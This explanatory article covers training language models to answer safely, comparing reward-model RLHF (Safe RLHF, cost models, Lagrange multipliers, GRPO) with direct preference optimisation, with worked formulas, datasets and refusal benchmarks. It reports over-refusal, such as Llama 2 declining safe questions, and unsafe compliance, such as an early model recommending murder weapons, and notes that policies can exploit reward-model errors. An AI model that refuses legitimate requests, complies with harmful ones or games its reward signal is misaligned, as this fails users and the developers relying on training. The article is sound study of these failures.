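# Training language models to respond safely: preference pairs compared with reinforcement learning from a learned reward model

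## How a model learns safe behaviour from comparisons

A large language model is a program that continues text. After only its initial training, it will continue a dangerous request in much the same way as a harmless one. Safety training makes the model decline dangerous requests or answer them harmlessly, while still answering everything else. Much of this work relies on comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and an algorithm then makes responses of the better kind more likely. The two main families of algorithm are reinforcement learning from human feedback with a reward model (reward-model RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reward-model RLHF, developers fit a separate network that scores responses, then train the language model to earn high scores. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a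 separate scoring network.

### One prompt, two responses

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how helpfulness and safety can conflict, using the prompt "How to become a serial killer". One response complies, and is more complete and better structured. The other refuses and explains the legal risks. The first is more helpful, if helpfulness means only how well a response does what the user asked, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who may record only one preference has to settle this conflict, and nobody who later trains on the label can tell how the annotator did so.

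Asking for a single judgment that combines helpfulness and safety makes the labels somewhat less reliable. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, agreement among them was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they asked about each separately. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. The gain in agreement is modest, and two-thirds agreement is still poor for a two-way choice, since coin flips would agree half the time. Every method in this field learns from labels that sensible people often disagree about.

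### From raw text to a policy

A model goes through two stages of training before it learns from comparisons. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate example responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model made by fine-tuning Meta's pretrained LLaMA-7B on 52,000 examples of instructions with responses. It was a serviceable chat assistant, but human annotators judged 53.08% of its responses harmful on a test set that included prompts for each of 14 kinds of harm. This suited the experiment, because comparisons are only informative about safety if a model sometimes gives a safe response and sometimes a harmful one to the same prompt.

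The third stage is preference training. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible response, and safety training shifts probability from harmful responses to safe ones. Before training starts, developers save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and during training they measure how far the policy has moved from it. In the first of their three rounds, Dai and colleagues used Alpaca-7B as the reference model, and in the second they used the model produced by the first round.

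### Turning comparisons into scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. An algorithm needs something more graded than that, and both families get it from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

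P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The expression on the right is the logistic function. It maps any difference, however large, to a probability between zero and one.

Suppose the refusal in the serial-killer example has a reward of 2 and the fuller answer a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should prefer the refusal. A difference of 3 would give 95 in 100, and equal rewards would give an even split. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt, and a plain reward model has no point on its scale that marks the border between safe and unsafe. (Dai and colleagues add such a point in a second network, the cost model, by training it on safe and unsafe labels as well as on rankings.)

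During training, the labels are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice. With the rewards above, a label favouring the refusal gives a loss of 0.31, while a label favouring the fuller answer gives a loss of 1.31 and changes the rewards more, in the opposite direction.

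With single labels, if half the annotators choose a refusal because it is safe and half choose advice for an aspiring serial killer because it is more complete, the best-fitting rewards for the two responses are equal. The fitted model then does not favour the refusal, although every annotator had a clear reason for their choice.

### The objective that both methods share

Reward-model RLHF and DPO take different routes to the same goal. Both look for the policy π that maximises

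E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the responses y that the policy generates for prompts x. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution over responses differs from that of the reference model π₀. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

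The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. A high beta keeps the policy close to that model even where moving away would increase the reward, while a low beta allows it to move far away for a higher reward. Developers want some penalty because the rewards are estimates from a limited set of comparisons, and there is less reason to trust them as the policy moves further from familiar responses. The penalty also helps to preserve what the model learned earlier.

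A toy case shows how strongly beta affects what a model learns from the same preference. Suppose that only two responses are possible, that the reference model refuses 20% of the time, and that the refusal's reward is higher by 1. The best policy can be computed exactly by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. With beta at 10, this policy refuses 22% of the time. With beta at 1 it refuses 40% of the time, and with beta at 0.1 more than 99.9%.

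Dai and colleagues set beta at 0.1 throughout. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) used 0.02 in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a later project from the same university. The two values are not directly comparable because the effect of beta depends on the scale of the rewards.

The methods differ in how they reach the maximum. Reward-model RLHF first fits a reward model, then has the policy write responses and uses their scores to improve it, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DPO expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses, so training needs only a single loss, similar to an ordinary classification loss.

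### What annotators were asked to judge

The comparisons come from datasets, and two from Peking University matter most here. The older is *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). For the first two weeks of that project, crowdworkers judged safety and ranked responses in one sitting. The workers and the researchers could not agree on what a harmless reply to a harmful prompt looks like, and much of the ranking data was unusable.

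The team therefore split the annotation into two stages. First, an annotator reads a prompt and one response together and checks them against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse. The annotator labels the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category, so a good answer to a terrible question can be safe. Next, an annotator ranks several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must rank above every unsafe one.

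When ranking responses for helpfulness, annotators were told to disregard law and morality, so if a user asked for a criminal plan, the more detailed and workable plan counted as more helpful. When ranking for harmlessness, they were to treat a flat refusal as safe, but a refusal that added advice, facts or legal grounds as safer. A model that learns faithfully from these rankings should therefore explain its refusals.

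The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. Annotators found it much easier to label a response safe or unsafe, where they agreed 81.68% of the time, than to rank responses by harmlessness, where they agreed 60.91% of the time.

PKU-SafeRLHF keeps this structure and extends it. Ji and colleagues collected 44,600 prompts, 265,000 prompt-and-response pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 preference pairs. The labels cover 19 harm categories, and each unsafe response also has a severity level. Harm is minor if simple personal measures would deal with it, moderate if it calls for professional or government intervention, and severe if it calls for national or international resources. Besides ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately, annotators gave a combined preference that weighs one against the other. OpenAI's GPT-4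 proposed labels with an analysis, which the annotators used to refine their judgements. If a study trains a model on this data and then uses GPT-4 to grade it, the grades are not fully independent of the training labels.

Two entries from the dataset show what the labels look like. In one, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response recommends an intermediary and an encrypted transfer. The other, which is preferred for both helpfulness and harmlessness, warns that bribery is illegal and suggests consulting a lawyer. In the second entry, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses describe the use of deceptive emails. Annotators labelled both responses unsafe and severe, but one still ranks as less harmful. The preferred response in a harmlessness pair can therefore be harmful, and an algorithm that receives only the ranking cannot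 detect this.

PKU-SafeRLHF has become a common test bed, partly because it is public and researchers can either train a reward model on it or run DPO on the same pairs. They can use separate or combined preferences, and can use the safety labels to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful. Ji and colleagues also deliberately kept to small models, since a laboratory can train one with seven or eight billion parameters on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

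The dataset's limits matter particularly for safety research. Models wrote 77.6% of the prompts, under instructions to break some safety guideline, so the data includes few innocent questions that merely sound dangerous. All the responses come from three fine-tuned Llama models. They are off-policy for anyone training a different model, which means that the model in training didn't write them and might never produce anything like them.

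### How researchers measure the result

The most common measure is the safe-response rate, also called the safety rate or harmless ratio, which is the share of a model's responses that a judge considers safe, usually on harmful prompts. The judge may be a person, a large model such as GPT-4 or a small classifier, and the choice greatly affects the result. Ji and colleagues ran several automatic judges on the same labelled pairs. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 5% of the unsafe ones, Meta's Llama Guard 59% and its successor Llama Guard 2 87%. Their own classifier caught 94%, but it had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same source. Comparing safe-response rates across papers therefore requires checking which judge each paper used.

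Attack success rate is the share of malicious prompts that draw an unsafe response. On the same set of prompts, it equals 100% minus the safe-response rate, but researchers generally use the term when someone has tried to get past the model's training, for example by disguising the request.

A model makes a false acceptance when it answers a prompt it should have refused, and a false refusal when it refuses a prompt it should have answered. Over-refusal is the tendency to make false refusals. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible.

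*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the older test for over-refusal. It contains 250 handwritten safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, with 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence inside video games. Another 200 questions are minimally edited, unsafe counterparts, so that killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes killing a person. The team sorted responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model scolds the user and then answers anyway.

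Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, so training was only part of the cause. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, which means the model is too sensitive to particular words.

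By 2024, XSTest had become too easy. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe questions properly. The prompts in their benchmark, OR-Bench, are generated by models instead of written by hand. A lightly restricted model writes toxic prompts, then rewrites each into several harmless prompts that still sound suspect. Three other models vote on whether each rewritten prompt is harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused, plus 600 toxic prompts as a control. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic, so a model with perfect judgement would still refuse a few.

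To judge helpfulness, a person or a strong model also compares two systems' responses to the same prompt and picks the more useful one. Researchers report the share of wins or convert the wins into scores with Elo, the chess rating system, which uses much the same formula as Bradley–Terry. On harmful prompts, a high helpfulness score under the BeaverTails definition can mean that a system gives useful advice on committing crimes.

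None of the safety figures can stand alone, as two useless models make plain:

| Measure | Prompts | Model that refuses everything | Model that helps with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-response rate (higher is better) | Harmful | 100% | Near 0% |
| Attack success rate (lower is better) | Malicious, often disguised | 0% | Near 100% |
| False acceptance (lower is better) | Harmful | 0% | 100% |
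| False refusal (lower is better) | Harmless but suspicious in wording | 100% | 0% |

The model that refuses everything gets the best possible score on three of the four rows, but Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Real systems can come close to these extremes. In the same tests, an early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with more unsafe questions than any other model.

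Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models from eight families by how many toxic prompts they rejected, then by how many harmless ones, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89. Most of the models that rejected more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. This does not prove that safety training must produce over-refusal, since the models differ in many other ways, and newer ones tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors. But it does mean that a higher safe-response rate, reported without a false-refusal rate, is weak evidence that a training method taught a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

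### Three views of what matters

Supporters of reward-model RLHF argue that scoring the policy's responses during training with a separate learned model gives developers better control over safety and its balance with helpfulness. Supporters of DPO argue that training directly on preference pairs can make a model as safe through a much simpler process. Others argue that the choice of algorithm matters less than where the responses come from, especially whether the model being trained wrote them.

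## The case for a learned reward model

A preference dataset covers a fixed set of prompts and responses, but after release a model receives prompts that nobody has labelled and writes responses that nobody has compared. Supporters of reward-model RLHF treat this gap as the main reason to train a separate scoring network. A network that has learned what annotators consider helpful or harmful can score anything the policy writes, including new mistakes it develops during training. Supporters also value the score because developers can use it to cap average harmfulness and maximise helpfulness within that limit. Dai and colleagues built Safe RLHF around this use of scores in 2023, and much later work on constrained safety training starts from their method.

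### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different final layer. Dai and colleagues replaced the layer of LLaMA-7B that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single number. The resulting model takes a prompt and a complete response as input. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, in two passes over the helpfulness comparisons.

The reward models from the three rounds of training ranked the preferred response higher in 76% to 78% of held-out pairs. Some of the misses probably come from noisy labels, since the annotators often disagreed with each other. Others are real errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

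### How PPO uses the scores

Once the reward model is trained, PPO needs only prompts and no more human labels. It repeatedly samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The current policy generates responses to each prompt. Dai and colleagues sampled two per prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat more likely, so that the policy would generate responses it normally would not. The reward model then scores each finished response, and the algorithm assigns that score to the last token. The algorithm also applies a KL penalty to every token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.69, and with beta at 0.1 the penalty for that token is 0.07.

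A raw score is hard to learn from, because a score of 2 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. PPO therefore trains another network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. The advantage is the reward the policy received minus the reward the critic predicted. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

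PPO then limits the update by comparing each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the response. With the limit that Dai and colleagues chose, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio passes 1.1, and stops rewarding decreases for a token with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.9. The limit matters because the advantages describe responses from the old policy and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. After the clipped update, the policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats.

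Dai and colleagues also mixed in supervised fine-tuning on the Alpaca data to keep the policy from losing general ability while it was trained to maximize the reward.

Training with a learned reward model takes a lot of memory. Standard PPO keeps four networks loaded: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a second critic that predicts cost, for a total of six. At 16-bit precision, a network with seven billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes, and the networks being trained need several times that for gradients and other working data.

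### A separate model for harm

In Safe RLHF, the reward model learns only from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model covers harm. For a pair in which w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s(w) · C(w)) − log σ(s(l) · C(l))

Here C is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The other two are classification terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

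Dai and colleagues show that the classification terms are also Bradley–Terry comparisons. They imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of zero. Labeling a response harmful then means judging it more harmful than this imaginary one. Nobody has to write the imaginary response, because only its cost enters the formula.

If the cost model gives the compliant answer to the serial-killer prompt a cost of 2 and the refusal a cost of −1, the ranking term contributes a loss of 0.05, and the classification terms contribute 0.13 for the compliant answer and 0.31 for the refusal. Adding ten to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.05, as it would in a plain reward model, but the refusal now has a cost of 9 and its classification term rises to 9. The classification labels therefore keep the costs from shifting freely and make zero the boundary between safe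 and unsafe answers.

The cost model classified 95.62% of held-out responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third. Accuracy probably fell because the later data contained harder cases. By then, the researchers were writing prompts specifically to defeat the model. Rankings still matter alongside the labels. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, training improved harmlessness far less.

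### From every response to the average

Ideally, every response to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't readily enforce this, because a policy can produce an enormous number of responses and training samples only a few of them. Dai and colleagues therefore constrained the expected cost, which is the average over prompts and responses, to at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the next two.

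They handled the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The objective becomes

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

where λ (lambda) is never negative and acts as a price on harm. PPO changes the policy to raise this quantity, while a separate rule changes λ to lower it. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the average cost is below the limit, λ falls. The rule is

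ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

where α (alpha) sets the speed of adjustment. The logarithm keeps λ positive. Because the right-hand side also contains λ, the price moves faster when it is already high.

Suppose that the limit is zero, λ starts at 1 and α is 0.1. If the policy's responses have an average cost of +2, ln(λ) rises from 0 to 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22. If the next average is −3, ln(λ) falls by 0.37 and λ becomes 0.85. Dai and colleagues divide the whole training signal by 1 + λ, so the reward gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ):

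| Average cost just measured | λ after the update | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| −3 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

In practice, the adjustment was gentler. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards, and used a moving average of the cost so that one unusual batch would not shift the balance sharply. They also split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, which keeps the pull towards the reference model constant as λ changes.

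### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran the pipeline three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the latest model wrote three to six responses per prompt, which gave crowdworkers 3 to 15 pairs to compare. The team trained new reward and cost models on the labels and then ran PPO. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

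Human annotators judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful on the team's evaluation prompts, compared with 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. When humans compared the two models' responses in pairs, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. GPT-4's judgments also showed improvement on both measures, but with a smaller gain in helpfulness (245 points) and a larger one in harmlessness (268 points).

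One of the attacks shows the kind of fault that repeated rounds of training can repair. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined, then recommended a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then declined again. Beaver-v3 refused throughout and suggested counselling. Another example is less clearly an improvement, because a student preparing for a debate might reasonably prefer the older model's answer. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, and Beaver-v3 refused on principle.

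These gains are large, but it is hard to know how much of them came from the algorithm. Each round also added new prompts and thousands of new human judgements of the model's latest responses, which might have helped a different algorithm too. Dai and colleagues didn't run DPO on the same data, but they did run ordinary PPO on the first-round responses, using a single overall preference for each pair. PPO made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did, which is decent evidence for treating the two qualities separately.

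### What scoring during training offers

Supporters first argue that a developer can add ten thousand prompts to PPO without new annotation, because the reward and cost models score the responses. This works only if the models' scores are accurate on new prompts, and harm seems to take more examples to learn than helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that accept images as well as text, and measured how accuracy grew with the number of labelled pairs. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly, but the cost model ranked only 54.5% correctly, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The cost model needed 15,000 pairs to reach 79.3%, and doubling that number added about one percentage point. A developer with a small safety dataset may therefore get a harm score that is nearly useless, even if the helpfulness score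 is good enough to use.

Supporters also point out that PPO trains the policy on its own responses. If the policy starts refusing requests but then giving the dangerous detail anyway, the cost model penalises those responses, and the next update makes them less likely. A fixed set of pairs from other models might contain no examples of this behaviour. The argument depends more on fresh responses from the policy than on PPO, and other training methods can use them too.

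The benefit of an adaptive safety weight is the claim most specific to Safe RLHF. To test it, Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation.

In theory, though, adaptation should not beat the right fixed weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out the best policy for any given λ. It shifts the reference model's probability towards responses with a high value of reward minus λ times cost, as in the two-response calculation with beta. Under mild conditions, one particular λ gives the policy that solves the constrained problem. A smaller λ leaves the average cost too high, and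 a larger one gives up helpfulness unnecessarily. A finer search by Dai and colleagues, say between 0.5 and 1, might have found a fixed weight that did as well as their adaptive one. The multiplier certainly avoids that search, which would take a full training run for every weight tried.

The evidence from image-and-text models supports that more modest claim. With a fixed weight, Ji and colleagues found that results depended heavily on its value, and the model wrote gibberish at the extremes. With an adaptive weight, win rates for both helpfulness and safety stayed around 70% whatever the starting value of λ. But simple updates sometimes made training collapse, so Ji and colleagues had to cap λ, and someone has to choose that cap.

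A learned score is also useful after training. Without changing a model's weights, Chittepu and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and returned the one with the best combination of reward and cost. They compared this with SafeDPO, a direct method with a built-in hard safety constraint. On Llama-3.2-3B, sampling matched or slightly beat SafeDPO on helpfulness and was close to it on harmlessness. Full Safe RLHF gave the best trade-off of all the methods they compared on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. Their main automatic judges were reward and cost models from the original Safe RLHF project, which may favour policies trained against similar models, but Safe RLHF also ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

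### What an average can hide

The weakest step in Safe RLHF is replacing a limit on the cost of every response with a limit on the average cost. Suppose that nine responses in ten have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of +20. The average is −0.7, which meets a limit of zero. This mixture would fail a stricter limit of −3, but it would pass if the nine harmless responses scored −6, even though the tenth would be just as harmful.

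The falling multiplier adds to the problem. Say a compliant answer to a dangerous request has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. With λ at 1, the refusal scores 4 and the compliant answer scores −1. With λ at 0.3, the compliant answer scores higher, at 1.8 against 1.2. If most prompts in the training mix are easy to answer safely, the average cost can stay low enough to bring λ down that far, and training then rewards compliance on the dangerous prompt. In the training run that Ji and colleagues plot, λ jumped to its cap early and had declined to zero by the end.

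Dai and colleagues acknowledged the relaxation and offered the adjustable limit as a way to control how often harmful responses occur. This control is indirect because many different rates of harm can produce the same average. After all three rounds, annotators still judged 2.45% of responses harmful.

### Putting a confidence level on the constraint

Even the average is only an estimate from a sample, so a policy that looks safe in training may exceed the limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* with a method that returns a trained model only if it passes a statistical test.

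They split the prompts into two sets. On the first, they train a policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. On the second set, which training never touches, they compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

average + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.10, so a policy needs an average cost of −0.10 or lower to pass a limit of zero. With 100 prompts, it would need about −0.65 or lower. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can fall back on the earlier model. Under the test's assumptions, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a policy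 that breaks the constraint.

Chittepu and colleagues checked this with 30 training runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and none returned an unsafe policy. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs with no unsafe policy would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theory. However, every policy passed its test, so the experiment did not show that the test can catch an unsafe one. In a second experiment, they tightened the limit in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF missed the limit at −9 and −12, while the new method met it at every step, with one run per setting.

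The pessimism doesn't seem to have reduced helpfulness. In a comparison on 100 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge, the new method's responses beat Safe RLHF's by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and by 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with the rest ties. A hundred prompts is too few to put much weight on the harmlessness margin.

The guarantee is narrower than "high-confidence safety" suggests. It concerns the average cost, so it permits the same rare failures as before. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection would undermine it. A less obvious weakness is that they trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the classification terms that tie zero to the border between safe and unsafe in Safe RLHF. Their test can establish that the average score is below zero, but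 a score below zero no longer indicates that a response is safe.

### Replacing the cost model and the multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the labels but object to the rankings. They argue that a ranking forces the cost model to score one of two harmless responses as more harmful, which can make it classify a safe answer as unsafe. They say this gets worse with more responses per prompt, because six responses yield 15 comparisons but only six labels.

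That count doesn't match the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it. Their classification terms run over pairs, so each response's label counts once for every pair that includes it, and the balance between rankings and labels stays the same however many responses there are. The examples that Pandit and colleagues give are more persuasive. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model rated this harmless reply unsafe, along with a reply that refused to help with data theft and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The cost model appears to react to alarming words, much as over-refusing chat models do.

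Pandit and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time on a test set they built themselves. They also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by no more than a chosen margin. The required λ is the largest possible reward divided by the margin, so with rewards of up to 10 and a margin of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. In their experiments, they used a moderate fixed value that wasn't based on the largest reward, so the proof doesn't strictly cover the models they trained. Human evaluators preferred those models in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.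 Pandit and colleagues concede that the method still enforces safety on average and not for each response, so the term "certifiable" overstates what it guarantees.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) goes further towards the original ideal by constraining the whole distribution of costs. The policy may not exceed any given cost more often than a reference policy does. If 1% of the reference policy's responses have a cost above 20, at most 1% of the new policy's responses may, however low its average cost. Developers can also give extra weight to the highest costs. In the reported experiments, the method improved harmlessness over Safe RLHF, including on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and kept helpfulness competitive. However, the constraint is only as strict as the reference policy, so a policy could satisfy it against Alpaca-7B and still give harmful responses half the time.

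### Dropping the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, is designed to reduce the computing resources that reinforcement learning needs by removing the critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.22, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The scores can come from a learned reward model or from written rules.

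Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, applied GRPO to safety. Their reward model rates each response from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, all weighted equally. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model on about 6,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The average safety rating on held-out prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.70 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 0.62 to 0.82 for the 7-billion model, and from 0.67 to 0.85 for the 14-billion model. The other three ratings also rose. They trained only small add-on layers, so even the largest model fitted on a single graphics processor.

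Replacing the reward model's four scores with one overall score made the smallest model slightly safer, at 0.72, but lowered its meaningfulness rating by 0.02 and made it refuse somewhat more than it needed to. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the first-round comparison in Safe RLHF, where separate ratings also made it easier to improve safety without making something else worse.

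The study by Li and colleagues is weak evidence for reinforcement learning over DPO. They ran neither PPO nor DPO for comparison, and most of their results come from the same reward model they trained against. In a small independent check, three annotators compared the seven-billion-parameter model's responses to 100 prompts before and after training. They preferred the trained version 72% of the time and the original 10%.

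Their equal weighting also drops the constraint that motivated Safe RLHF. An answer that rates 1.0 on politeness, meaningfulness and actionability but only 0.2 on safety averages 0.8. A polite, safe refusal that rates 0.5 on meaningfulness and actionability averages 0.75, so training would favour the dangerous answer. Li and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum safety rating but didn't test this. Dividing by the standard deviation is also risky, because four nearly identical refusals that score between 0.91 and 0.93 produce advantages as large as those of a group that ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The policy may then learn mostly from noise in the reward model.

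## The case for training directly on preference pairs

GRPO removes the critic from reinforcement learning but keeps the reward model. DPO removes both, and the policy generates no responses during training. A developer needs only the policy, the reference model and a file of preference pairs. Supporters argue that this loses nothing essential, because the probabilities of a trained policy already contain the reward that a separate network would learn. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and proved a precise version of that claim.

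### From the shared objective to one loss

DPO starts from the same objective as reward-model RLHF, which is the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any one prompt, the best policy has a known form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The normalising constant Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

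r(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · ln Z

This second formula also shows why no other policy can do better than π*. Substituting it for the reward turns the objective into β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

As a recipe, the formula for π* is useless, because nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, and Z is a sum over responses of every length. But preference data depends only on differences in reward. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β · ln Z, and subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

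P(a preferred to b) = σ(β · ln(π*(a) / π₀(a)) − β · ln(π*(b) / π₀(b)))

Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible responses, the reference model refuses 20% of the time, the refusal's reward is higher by 1, and beta is 1. The best policy then refuses 40.5% of the time. The logarithm of 0.405/0.2 is 0.70 for the refusal, and the logarithm of 0.595/0.8 is −0.30 for the other response. These differ by 1, which is the difference in reward, so anyone who knows the two models' probabilities can recover it.

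To turn this into a training method, Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of each recorded choice:

loss = −ln σ(m), where m = β · ln(π(a) / π₀(a)) − β · ln(π(b) / π₀(b))

Here a is the preferred response, b is the dispreferred one and m is the margin between them. The loss is the same as the ordinary one for fitting a reward model, except that the implicit reward, β · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), replaces a separate network's score.

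The substitution doesn't restrict which preferences a model can learn. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every group of such reward functions contains exactly one with the implicit form, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability and beta is above zero. But the theorem concerns what a policy can represent, so it doesn't establish that DPO on a few thousand pairs will produce the same policy as PPO with a reward model fitted to those pairs.

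*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that the KL penalty enters DPO only implicitly, through the reference model in the loss. PPO measures the penalty on responses the policy has just generated, while DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. No term in the DPO loss therefore directly measures how far the policy has moved on other responses.

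### One safety pair, worked through

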